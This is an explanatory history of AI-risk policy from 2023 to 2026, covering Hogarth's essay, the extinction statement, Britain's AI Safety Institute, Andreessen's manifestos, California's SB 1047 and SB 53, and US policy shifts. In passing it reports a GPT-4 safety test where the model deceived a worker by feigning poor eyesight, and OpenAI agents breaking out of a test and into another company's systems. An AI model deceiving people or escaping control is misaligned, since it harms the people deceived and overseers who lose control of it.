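Sanders quoted the two open letters in a bill that lacked majority support. In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, read out a warning about human extinction in a speech that also announced a new public body to test AI models. His government had already committed £100 million to the work. Two texts warning about AI circulated around his government that year. One was a long newspaper essay by Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak appointed to a government role two months later. The other was a single sentence, which is much easier to trace in the official record.

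### Hogarth on "God-like AI"

In April 2023, the *Financial Times* published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* by Ian Hogarth, who had founded the music start-up Songkick and invested in more than 50 AI companies. The essay opens with a dinner in London that February, where Hogarth asked an AI researcher how far away artificial general intelligence was. The researcher replied, "It's possible from now onwards." Hogarth wrote that he went home, thought about his four-year-old, and grew angry that a few private companies were making decisions that could affect every life on Earth.

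Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own and can transform the world around it. He wrote that nobody had built one or could say exactly when someone would, but that it might bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". By his figures, the computing power used to train the largest models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years, and research on controlling them had not kept up. For their 2021 *State of AI* report, he and his co-author had found fewer than 100 people at the main laboratories working on alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. Alignment researchers made up about 2 percent of DeepMind's staff and 7 percent of OpenAI's.

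Hogarth wanted two sets of rules. Governments could regulate narrow, useful AI as they regulate new medicines, through trials. They should treat attempts to build God-like AI as they treat gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses and can make them more dangerous. Governments have sometimes halted that research. In a thought experiment he called "The Island", researchers could try to build such systems only inside one highly secure, offline facility, and could sell nothing until they had proved it safe. His precedent was Cern, the intergovernmental physics laboratory. More immediately, he wanted public officials to question AI leaders under oath. He disclosed that he had signed the pause letter and owned a small stake in Anthropic.

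Most of the essay was more careful than its title, but two claims were not. Hogarth wrote that the most powerful models were starting to seek power and deceive people. His example was a safety test in which GPT-4 persuaded a worker to solve a visual puzzle for it by pretending to have poor eyesight. One staged test was weak evidence for such a broad claim in 2023, though OpenAI's runaway agents provided much better evidence in July 2026. He also forecast that models trained in 2024 would use up to 100 times the computing power of the largest existing ones, but the largest known training runs that year used far less than that.

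### How he came to work for the government

Hogarth predicted that it would probably take a catastrophe to wake up governments. There had been no catastrophe when the British government made him chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary, on June 18. By the standard used here, the essay and the appointment are connected only by timing. The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, mentions his annual report, his companies and his visiting professorship, but not the essay. TIME's profile *Ian Hogarth* (2023) calls the essay "viral" and describes the appointment in the next sentence, but doesn't claim that one led to the other.

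The government announced the taskforce in March 2023, a month before Hogarth's essay appeared, so the essay cannot explain why it was created. The announcement came in the Integrated Review Refresh, a paper on security and foreign policy. More powerful people than Hogarth, including the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague, also advocated a taskforce that answered directly to the prime minister, in the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose*. Hogarth was already known in policy circles. The AI Now Institute later quoted his 2018 essay "AI Nationalism", in which he asked whether Britain should have stopped Google from buying DeepMind.

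Downing Street had also been hearing private warnings about AI for years without changing its policy. In The Spectator's *Mind games*, a former Downing Street adviser recalled talking to researchers who thought they were much closer to superintelligent AI than anyone was saying publicly, and some of whom were frightened. He had worked under Dominic Cummings, who left in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Yet *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the official strategy of 2022 as "pro-innovation", with existing regulators taking a light touch.

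The essay probably helped Hogarth, since it showed that a well-connected investor was worried enough to criticise his own industry. But the government adopted none of the essay's main proposals. Ministers did not build an Island or restrict who could buy advanced chips for training. Hogarth told TIME that the taskforce would prioritise nearer risks, such as cyberattacks and engineered pathogens.

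Hogarth had more influence through the job than through the essay. In April the government had said the £100 million was for seizing the opportunities of AI as well as for making it safe. But in June Hogarth wrote "We have £100m to spend on AI safety" in a thread advertising for staff, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *UK Foundation Model Task Force*. He took no salary and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

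### Twenty-two words

On May 30, 2023, between Hogarth's essay and his appointment, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories endorsed a one-sentence text: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the first day, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included the heads of the three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Bill Gates, US congressman Ted Lieu and several professors at Chinese universities also signed. Yann LeCun and Meta's other leaders did not.

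The company heads could sign because signing the one-sentence statement didn't commit them to doing anything. Altman could sign it and keep training models, whereas signing the pause letter would have meant calling for a halt to his own company's next model. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long list of proposed measures "dilutes the message". He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. The center had first shown it to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, and it then spread through the laboratories. The Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that the signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it.

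The signatures on the extinction statement are easier to interpret than those on the pause letter because there was only one claim to agree with. The center said it wanted to publicize how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and a list of names does that. The statement was also short enough for a reporter to print in full in the opening paragraphs of *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), and for politicians to fit into a speech.

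The sentence was not overstated. It included no date or probability, and someone who thought the chance of extinction was only a few percent could reasonably agree that preventing it should be a priority. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", went further by making a claim about the size of the danger, which nobody had evidence to support. The two versions are easy to confuse, and some people who later cited the statement remembered the stronger one.

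### From the sentence to Bletchley

Sunak shared the statement on Twitter almost at once and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. In June, at London Tech Week, he said that the pioneers of AI were themselves warning about its dangers, and announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. Asked whether he believed in existential risk, he mentioned jobs and misuse first, and then risks that some people put "alongside things like pandemics or nuclear war", according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

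The statement may have influenced Sunak before the public saw it, but the evidence is unclear. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, that Sunak asked Altman, Hassabis and Amodei at Downing Street in May 2023 why they had signed such a worrying declaration. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) dates that meeting to May 24, six days before the statement came out. Someone may have told Sunak about the signatures in advance, or the two sources may have merged separate conversations.

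Either way, Sunak had already taken up the subject. The participants discussed "existential threats" that day, according to Fox Business' *British Prime Minister, AI company leaders vow to work together*. TIME reported that Sunak also invited the three men to a summit that Britain was planning and got them to agree to share models before release. If that account is right, Britain was already planning the summit and had the access agreement before the statement was public. Hassabis also briefed Sunak privately in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

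The statement's influence after publication is easier to document. On September 13 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in full to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023). She then proposed a global panel on the risks and benefits of AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). She also urged legislators to finish the AI Act, which was well under way before the statement.

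Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered at the Royal Society in London on October 26. He reassured people that they did not need to lose sleep over the risk, and said some experts thought it would never happen. But since so many of the biggest developers were warning about it, he said, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He then described how he was founding an AI Safety Institute, hosting the summit the following week, and investing in AI's benefits.

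This is documented influence, and a much stronger case of it than the findings in Sanders's bill. Sunak named the warning, gave it as a reason and announced something he had the power to do. He might well have done the same without the warning, because the taskforce already had its money and staff, and on the same day the government published its own analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence services. The statement probably helped Sunak mainly by letting him talk about extinction on someone else's authority. Not everyone accepted that authority. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineering professor, responded in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that "extrapolation is a very inexact process".

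The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, but it does not mention extinction. Sunak also announced that governments would get early access to companies' models, though Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, found the announcement light on detail. The participants commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, much as Sunak had proposed, and Bengio, one of the statement's most prominent signatories, became its chair.

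### The institute after Sunak

The institute is a better test of whether the effect lasted than a speech or a declaration, which can be forgotten in a month. It began with £100 million in public money, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, and recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, according to TIME, at least three of them before their public launch. Testers check whether a model could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, or could escape its makers' control. Without entering classified information, they test whether a model could help build a dangerous virus by asking it about a harmless one that requires the same skills.

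The institute had no legal power to make a company do anything. In the summer of 2023 British officials asked the laboratories for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, which are a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused, and the officials dropped the request, privately admitting it had been a mistake. The institute often did not disclose its results or whether a company had acted on them. It could not certify that a model was safe. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the science of testing was too weak to rule out every risk. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but it had not brought any to Parliament by January 2025.

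In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Sunak had promised in 2023 that it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers.

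At the end of 2026, the institute was still testing new models, some of them before release. It had outlasted two prime ministers, and Andy Burnham had taken office in July (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had become the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Imperial College London.

Political interest in the danger was less steady than the institute's work. The New Statesman reported that Hassabis, who had discussed existential threats with Sunak, presented AI to Keir Starmer's cabinet as a solution to the government's problems. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, complained to Fortune (2026) about how far she had to scroll to find the news. Her complaint is weak evidence about public attention, but the extinction statement, a single sentence about a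 hypothetical danger, had made headlines around the world in 2023.

### Did the companies gain, and did present harms lose?

Experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* said that Sunak was too concerned about speculative catastrophes and not concerned enough about the damage AI was already doing. On the eve of the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's trade union federation, protested in an open letter that the government had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that other critics had dismissed the May statement as more industry hype.

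They argue first that company leaders benefit from warning about extinction. A product that might end the world sounds extremely powerful, which attracts investors, and an executive who warns about it gets invited to help write the rules. Altman had supported government licences for the largest models shortly before he signed the statement, and a licence is a smaller burden for a rich company than for a new competitor. They also argue, as critics of the pause letter had, that future dangers distract from present harms.

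*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) goes through the arguments premise by premise and finds them largely unsupported. The paper isn't neutral, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, but some of its points are good. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom than any warning. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, so it would be odd for AI companies to exaggerate theirs and invite regulation. Attention is not a fixed quantity either, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as larger risks. Later experiments examined whether the public, rather than officials, becomes distracted.

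Hogarth, in his essay, and the Center for AI Safety, in its press release, answered this criticism much as the Future of Life Institute had answered its own critics, by saying that present and future harms both need attention. Sunak likewise promised that Britain's AI Safety Institute would explore "all the risks". Swoboda and colleagues add that an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as climate summits put warming ahead of local air pollution.

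That is a fair defence of a two-day meeting, but less so of a permanent institute. In 2025, about 15 months after Sunak promised to cover every kind of harm, the government stopped the institute from focusing on bias, which is roughly what the critics had feared. There is no sign that warnings about extinction caused the decision. A different government made it, more than a year after Bletchley, while presenting AI as a source of economic growth.

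The charge about profit is harder to assess, because both sides had commercial interests. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that existing problems deserved full attention, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the summit's emphasis on existential risk. Both had reason to fear strict rules for powerful models. Some signatories had also long held their views. Hogarth quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, calling AI the "number one risk for this century" in 2011, when the company was a year old and had almost nothing to sell.

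The companies ended 2023 in a very comfortable position, with seats at the summit, a prime minister who said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and a testing arrangement they could refuse to extend. But Britain had chosen light regulation in 2022, before any of these warnings, and had little legal power over companies based mostly in the United States. Without the warnings, the companies would probably still have faced no binding rules, and no government testers either.

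## Marc Andreessen's manifestos, the fight over California's SB 1047 and the turn against safety rules

Critics of the extinction statement, who wanted more attention to present harms, suspected that it served the AI companies. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the same accusation, but he wanted fewer rules. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), later helped lead the opposition to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Officials in Donald Trump's second administration used very similar arguments while dismantling federal AI safety policy. By the spring of 2026, however, the administration was discussing whether to inspect new models before release.

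### Andreessen's case for speed

Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) openly replies to that spring's warnings about AI, and links to coverage of the pause letter and to Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*. Andreessen said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

He argued that intelligence improves almost everything people care about, so machines that add to it will too. Every child would have an "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate" tutor. Science would speed up, wages would rise, and even wars would kill fewer people because commanders would get better advice.

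He then dismissed four of five fears about AI: that it would kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He accepted the fifth, that it would help bad people do bad things, but thought existing laws and defensive uses of AI could deal with it. He argued that companies should build AI as fast as they could, and that open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, should face no regulation. He thought the greatest risk was that China would get ahead.

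To explain why anyone disagreed with him, Andreessen borrowed an economists' story about Prohibition, in which Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers got rich from the ban. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared disaster, and the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted rules that would protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He suspected that paid safety researchers were bootleggers too. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, and gave the banking reforms after 2008 as an example because the biggest banks grew larger under them.

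Altman's recent support for government licences gave some reason to suspect self-interest. But a rule can be needed even if someone profits from it, and Andreessen admitted that attacking people's motives was not enough. He also had a financial interest, since by 2024 his firm had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, all of which could expect to save money if there were no rules.

In October, Andreessen (2023) went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented, had it not been blocked, were "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names for a six-decade campaign against technology, though he said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) pointed out that a16z had its own code of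 ethics and that Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, which employed a large trust and safety staff.

### Which of his claims were overstated

Both of Andreessen's manifestos are hype. Most of their promises, including the infinitely patient tutor, have no date, so nobody can call them late. Several of his flat denials went beyond the evidence available when he made them.

Andreessen wrote that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a system doesn't have to be alive to pursue a goal, as any chess program shows. He also said that people would control AI like any other technology. That claim looks much weaker since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026. Whether or not those agents wanted anything, OpenAI clearly did not control them. In notes on the essay, the critic Alan Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen calls AI boundlessly compassionate when he describes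 its benefits, but only maths and code when he describes its dangers.

Two centuries of history supported Andreessen's view on jobs, since new machines had destroyed particular jobs but left more work overall. But he concluded that technology "never will" destroy jobs, and in the manifesto he claimed that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". The theory doesn't guarantee that. It shows that someone who is worse at everything can still gain by trading, but not that they will earn a living wage. If machines became cheap and good enough, the only work people could find might pay too little to live on.

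He also wrote that every proposed bad use of AI he knew of was already illegal. But in 2023 many American states had no law against publishing fake sexual images of an adult without consent, and Congress made it a federal crime only in May 2025. The murder charge is also flawed because it counts the people who might die because of a delay but not those a delay might save. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) complained more generally that he ignored or belittled evidence of harm.

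Andreessen's best point was to ask what would falsify the belief that AI will kill everyone, and how people would know they were entering a danger zone. Yudkowsky's article didn't answer this. A California state senator soon offered a partial answer with SB 1047, a bill that named specific harms and would have required companies to test for them.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, published an outline of his bill in September 2023 and introduced it as SB 1047 the following February. Its sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had published the extinction statement. The bill's findings mention weapons of mass destruction but cite no open letter or essay, so the statement's influence on the bill is not documented. The two are connected by more than timing, though, because the group also helped to supply the proposal.

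In its final form, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) one of these, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Defending the bill in July 2024, Wiener said that no publicly released model had yet reached the main threshold.

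SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. Companies would have to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and could not punish employees who raised concerns. Penalties could reach 10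 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

### The letters, and the claims about jail

The state Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, and the serious opposition came afterwards. In an open letter, a16z said the bill would "stifle open-source AI". Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, organised another letter, and the dozens of founders who signed it claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

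Wiener (2024) called this false in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. The bill at that stage required companies to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a wrong prediction about a model would not qualify. In August a16z (2024) replied that an officer would have to swear to vague judgements, such as how large a harm might be, and could fear prosecution for leaving out some remote disaster. That is a reasonable complaint about drafting, but it is much weaker than the overstated claim Y Combinator had made to founders.

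The argument over liability was more even. Wiener said that people could already sue any developer whose model harmed them, and that his bill added only a narrow power for the attorney general, who could sue "if and only if" a company neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. This understated the attorney general's power. Even the final, softened text allowed penalties when a violation created an imminent threat to public safety, and let the attorney general seek a court order without waiting for a catastrophe.

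Wiener also insisted that the $100 million threshold exempted start-ups. The firm answered that several of its start-ups had raised more than that, but the threshold applied to the cost of training one model, not to money raised from investors. The firm had a better argument about fine-tuning, for which the bill then set a computing threshold but no minimum cost. Wiener later added a minimum cost.

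On open source, he correctly said that the shutdown rule applied only to models still in the developer's control. But the bill also required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies of their models would not cause critical harm. A company can't supervise how strangers modify a model it has given away, so the bill would have made open release riskier for a company like Meta, without banning it.

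Opponents' claims spread partly because prominent people repeated them. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up a16z had backed, published an article against the bill, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California sent a letter opposing it. According to *Lies and deception*, a critique of the campaign, both contained false claims. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited the article and the letter when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members. This is how Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade works, and here it helped people who thought the danger was exaggerated.

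The members' letter claimed, for example, that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not exist. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the bill's supporters, said that the guidance had come out in July and that the bill did not make it compulsory. The final text requires developers only to "consider" such guidance.

Supporters wrote letters too. In August, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig urged California's leaders to pass the bill, and in September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies did the same. Elon Musk backed it, although it would have covered his own company.

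The fight also tested Andreessen's story about bootleggers, in which big companies want safety rules as protection from competitors. If that were right, they should have welcomed a bill that exempted nearly everyone else, but most of the companies he had accused opposed it, as he did. Meta and Google fiercely opposed it, according to ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies*. So did OpenAI, though it said it preferred federal rules, so its opposition doesn't prove that it disliked every kind of regulation. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* also lists as opponents the trade association TechNet and the AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM. Anthropic was a partial exception, but it came round only after Wiener had weakened the bill.

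### The amendments and the veto

In August Wiener replaced the criminal penalty for perjury with civil penalties. He dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave some of its work to an existing agency under a nine-member board. Anthropic's Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Senator Scott Wiener's office reported that the Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and that the Senate approved the final version 29 to 9 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Other tallies differ by a vote.

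Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought it should have considered whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, instead of applying strict standards to everything a large model did. Early in the message, he mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

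Newsom's veto was the result Andreessen's firm wanted, but his veto message rejected Andreessen's argument. Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought Newsom had the problem backwards. He argued that the rules must apply to development, because nobody can enforce limits on what users do with a dangerous system once a company has built it. Newsom's reasoning has another weakness, which is that the possible danger of small models is a reason to cover them too, not to exempt the largest ones.

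### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts co-led by Fei-Fei Li to recommend an approach. Senator Scott Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, partly on the group's report, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after the veto. Wiener's office said the bill wrote into law promises that companies had already made.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
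|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one that meets a legal standard of reasonable care | Publish and follow one, with much of the content left to the company |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release, but a public report on each new model |
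| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require a developer to be able to shut a model down, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

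SB 53 keeps the computing threshold that Newsom had criticised in SB 1047, and it focuses even more on the biggest companies. His main stated objection to SB 1047 therefore can't have been the decisive one, unless he changed his mind within a year. The bills differ far more in the consequences for a company that gets safety wrong. Under SB 1047 a developer could have had to pay heavily for releasing a dangerous model, while SB 53 mainly requires it to disclose its plans, follow them and report what goes wrong.

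### The turn in Washington

Trump revoked President Biden's AI executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers to test the most powerful models and share the results with the government. Three days later, Trump signed a replacement order aimed at removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety", and suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their competitors. He later said he had read the forecast "AI 2027". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" and a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means companies bend the rules in their own favour.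 In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

This is the argument Andreessen made in 2023, including the part about bootleggers. He had easy access to the people now making it. He endorsed Trump in July 2024 and spent much of the time after the election at Trump's Florida home, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at his firm, became a White House adviser on AI. But no official text names either of his essays as a reason for the new policy, and he could make his case to officials in person without relying on the essays.

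Overriding state laws was much harder than repealing an order. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by a single vote, including a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate's version threatened states with the loss of federal broadband money. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes the lobbying in the last week of June. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, said it was spending at least a million dollars on advertisements supporting the ban. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, wrote against it, and the Republican senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul reportedly asked their leader to drop it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

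A second attempt to pass a ban, by attaching it to the annual defence bill, failed that December. Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and again threatened some states' broadband funds. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration also pressured legislators. In 2026 officials pressed Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon safety bills, according to Axios reporting that Platformer cites.

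### Backlash, money, the election or China

Organised backlash against the warnings certainly explains part of the turn against safety rules. Andreessen said he was answering a panic in Washington, and Vance and Sacks attacked the people who had raised the alarm. But the essays and open letters alone did not provoke much organised lobbying. That came with SB 1047, which could have cost companies money.

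The election explains the repeal better than the warnings do. In 2023 Trump had promised to cancel Biden's order, the 2024 Republican platform repeated the promise, and on the day he revoked it he also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders. He would very probably have revoked it even if nobody had written an open letter. Andreessen's switch to supporting Trump had causes unrelated to AI safety. The encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* cites the *New York Times* for one of them, Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires.

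Anyone could argue from rivalry with China. Andreessen ended his first essay with it, a16z told Wiener that Chinese companies were catching up, and Trump's replacement order was about American leadership. But it wasn't always an argument against safety. At a House hearing on China the same week as the fight over the state ban, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention.

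That hearing and the 99 to 1 vote are evidence against a broad political backlash to safety rules. Senators had many reasons to protect state laws, including children's safety and musicians' rights, so the vote was not an endorsement of the 2023 warnings. But hostility to the rules was strongest in the White House and among investors, and most of Congress did not share it.

### The reversal of 2026

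In the spring of 2026 the administration began to reconsider. The *New York Times*, which Platformer quotes, reported that officials were discussing an executive order to create a working group on AI oversight, and that one option was a formal government review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their new models, which the renamed safety institute would test.

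Platformer attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the government saw it as a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, while the National Security Agency used the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Platformer's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which is a reason for some care with his account of the model's influence. But the officials' behaviour fits that account well, because they restricted and used Mythos as people do when they think a tool is dangerous.

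The administration had other motives too. It was trying to keep Anthropic out of defence contracts because the company would not let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. The administration also said Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve government customers, which Anthropic denied. Some critics feared that officials would use safety reviews to block models whose politics they disliked.

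None of these accounts credits a viral text with the reversal. The extinction statement may be indirectly linked to it through Britain, since Sunak had quoted the statement when he announced Britain's testing institute, and the *Times* reported that the American review might resemble a British one. No one in the reports makes that connection.

Trump's order followed in June. It called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. Andreessen had warned in 2023 that safety advocates would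 create a market of government-approved AI companies. Trump, whom he endorsed, came closer to creating one than Biden did.

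## Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and the idea of a national AI project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a 22-year-old who had just lost his job at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. He predicted that AI would match human researchers by about 2027 and that the government would then take charge of it, as it had taken charge of nuclear physics in the Second World War. Andreessen had also started from the rivalry with China, but he wanted the government to leave AI companies alone so that the United States would stay ahead.

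Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him that April. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his account that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and that the company considered this a leak. His essay warns at length about loss of control and war, but its main message is that AI will soon give enormous power to whoever builds it first, so it is closer to hype than to alarm.

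### Counting factors of ten

In the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. He attributed part of the improvement to greater computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as it had for GPT-2.

Better algorithms supplied another part. A new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation has the same effect as a computer ten times larger. Aschenbrenner therefore added the two kinds of progress on a single scale, which he called "effective compute". The table gives his estimates in factors of ten.

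| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 | 2 (very likely) to 3 (plausible) |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

Five factors of ten is a 100,000-fold increase. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a laboratory with that much more effective compute could train an equally good model in about a minute. Aschenbrenner expected the increase to produce another jump in ability as large as the one from preschooler to high-school student.

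Aschenbrenner's best guess was that computing and algorithms would together bring a 100,000-fold gain over four years. That is ten times what the trends he based it on imply, though he wrote that his forecast only required "believing in straight lines on a graph". He put long-run growth at half a factor of ten a year for computing and the same for algorithms, which makes 10,000 times over four years, slightly less than the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. To reach his best guess, computing has to grow by the three factors of ten he called plausible instead of the two he called very likely.

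He also added "unhobbling", his word for removing obvious limits on how a model can use the ability it already has. A model that has to answer a hard maths problem instantly does much worse than one that can write out its steps. On a set of tasks from the evaluation group METR, GPT-4 scored 5 percent in its raw form, 20 percent as OpenAI released it, and nearly 40 percent with further training and better tools. Aschenbrenner thought gains like these were about as important as the growth in computing, but he could not put them on the same scale, so he left them out of the total.

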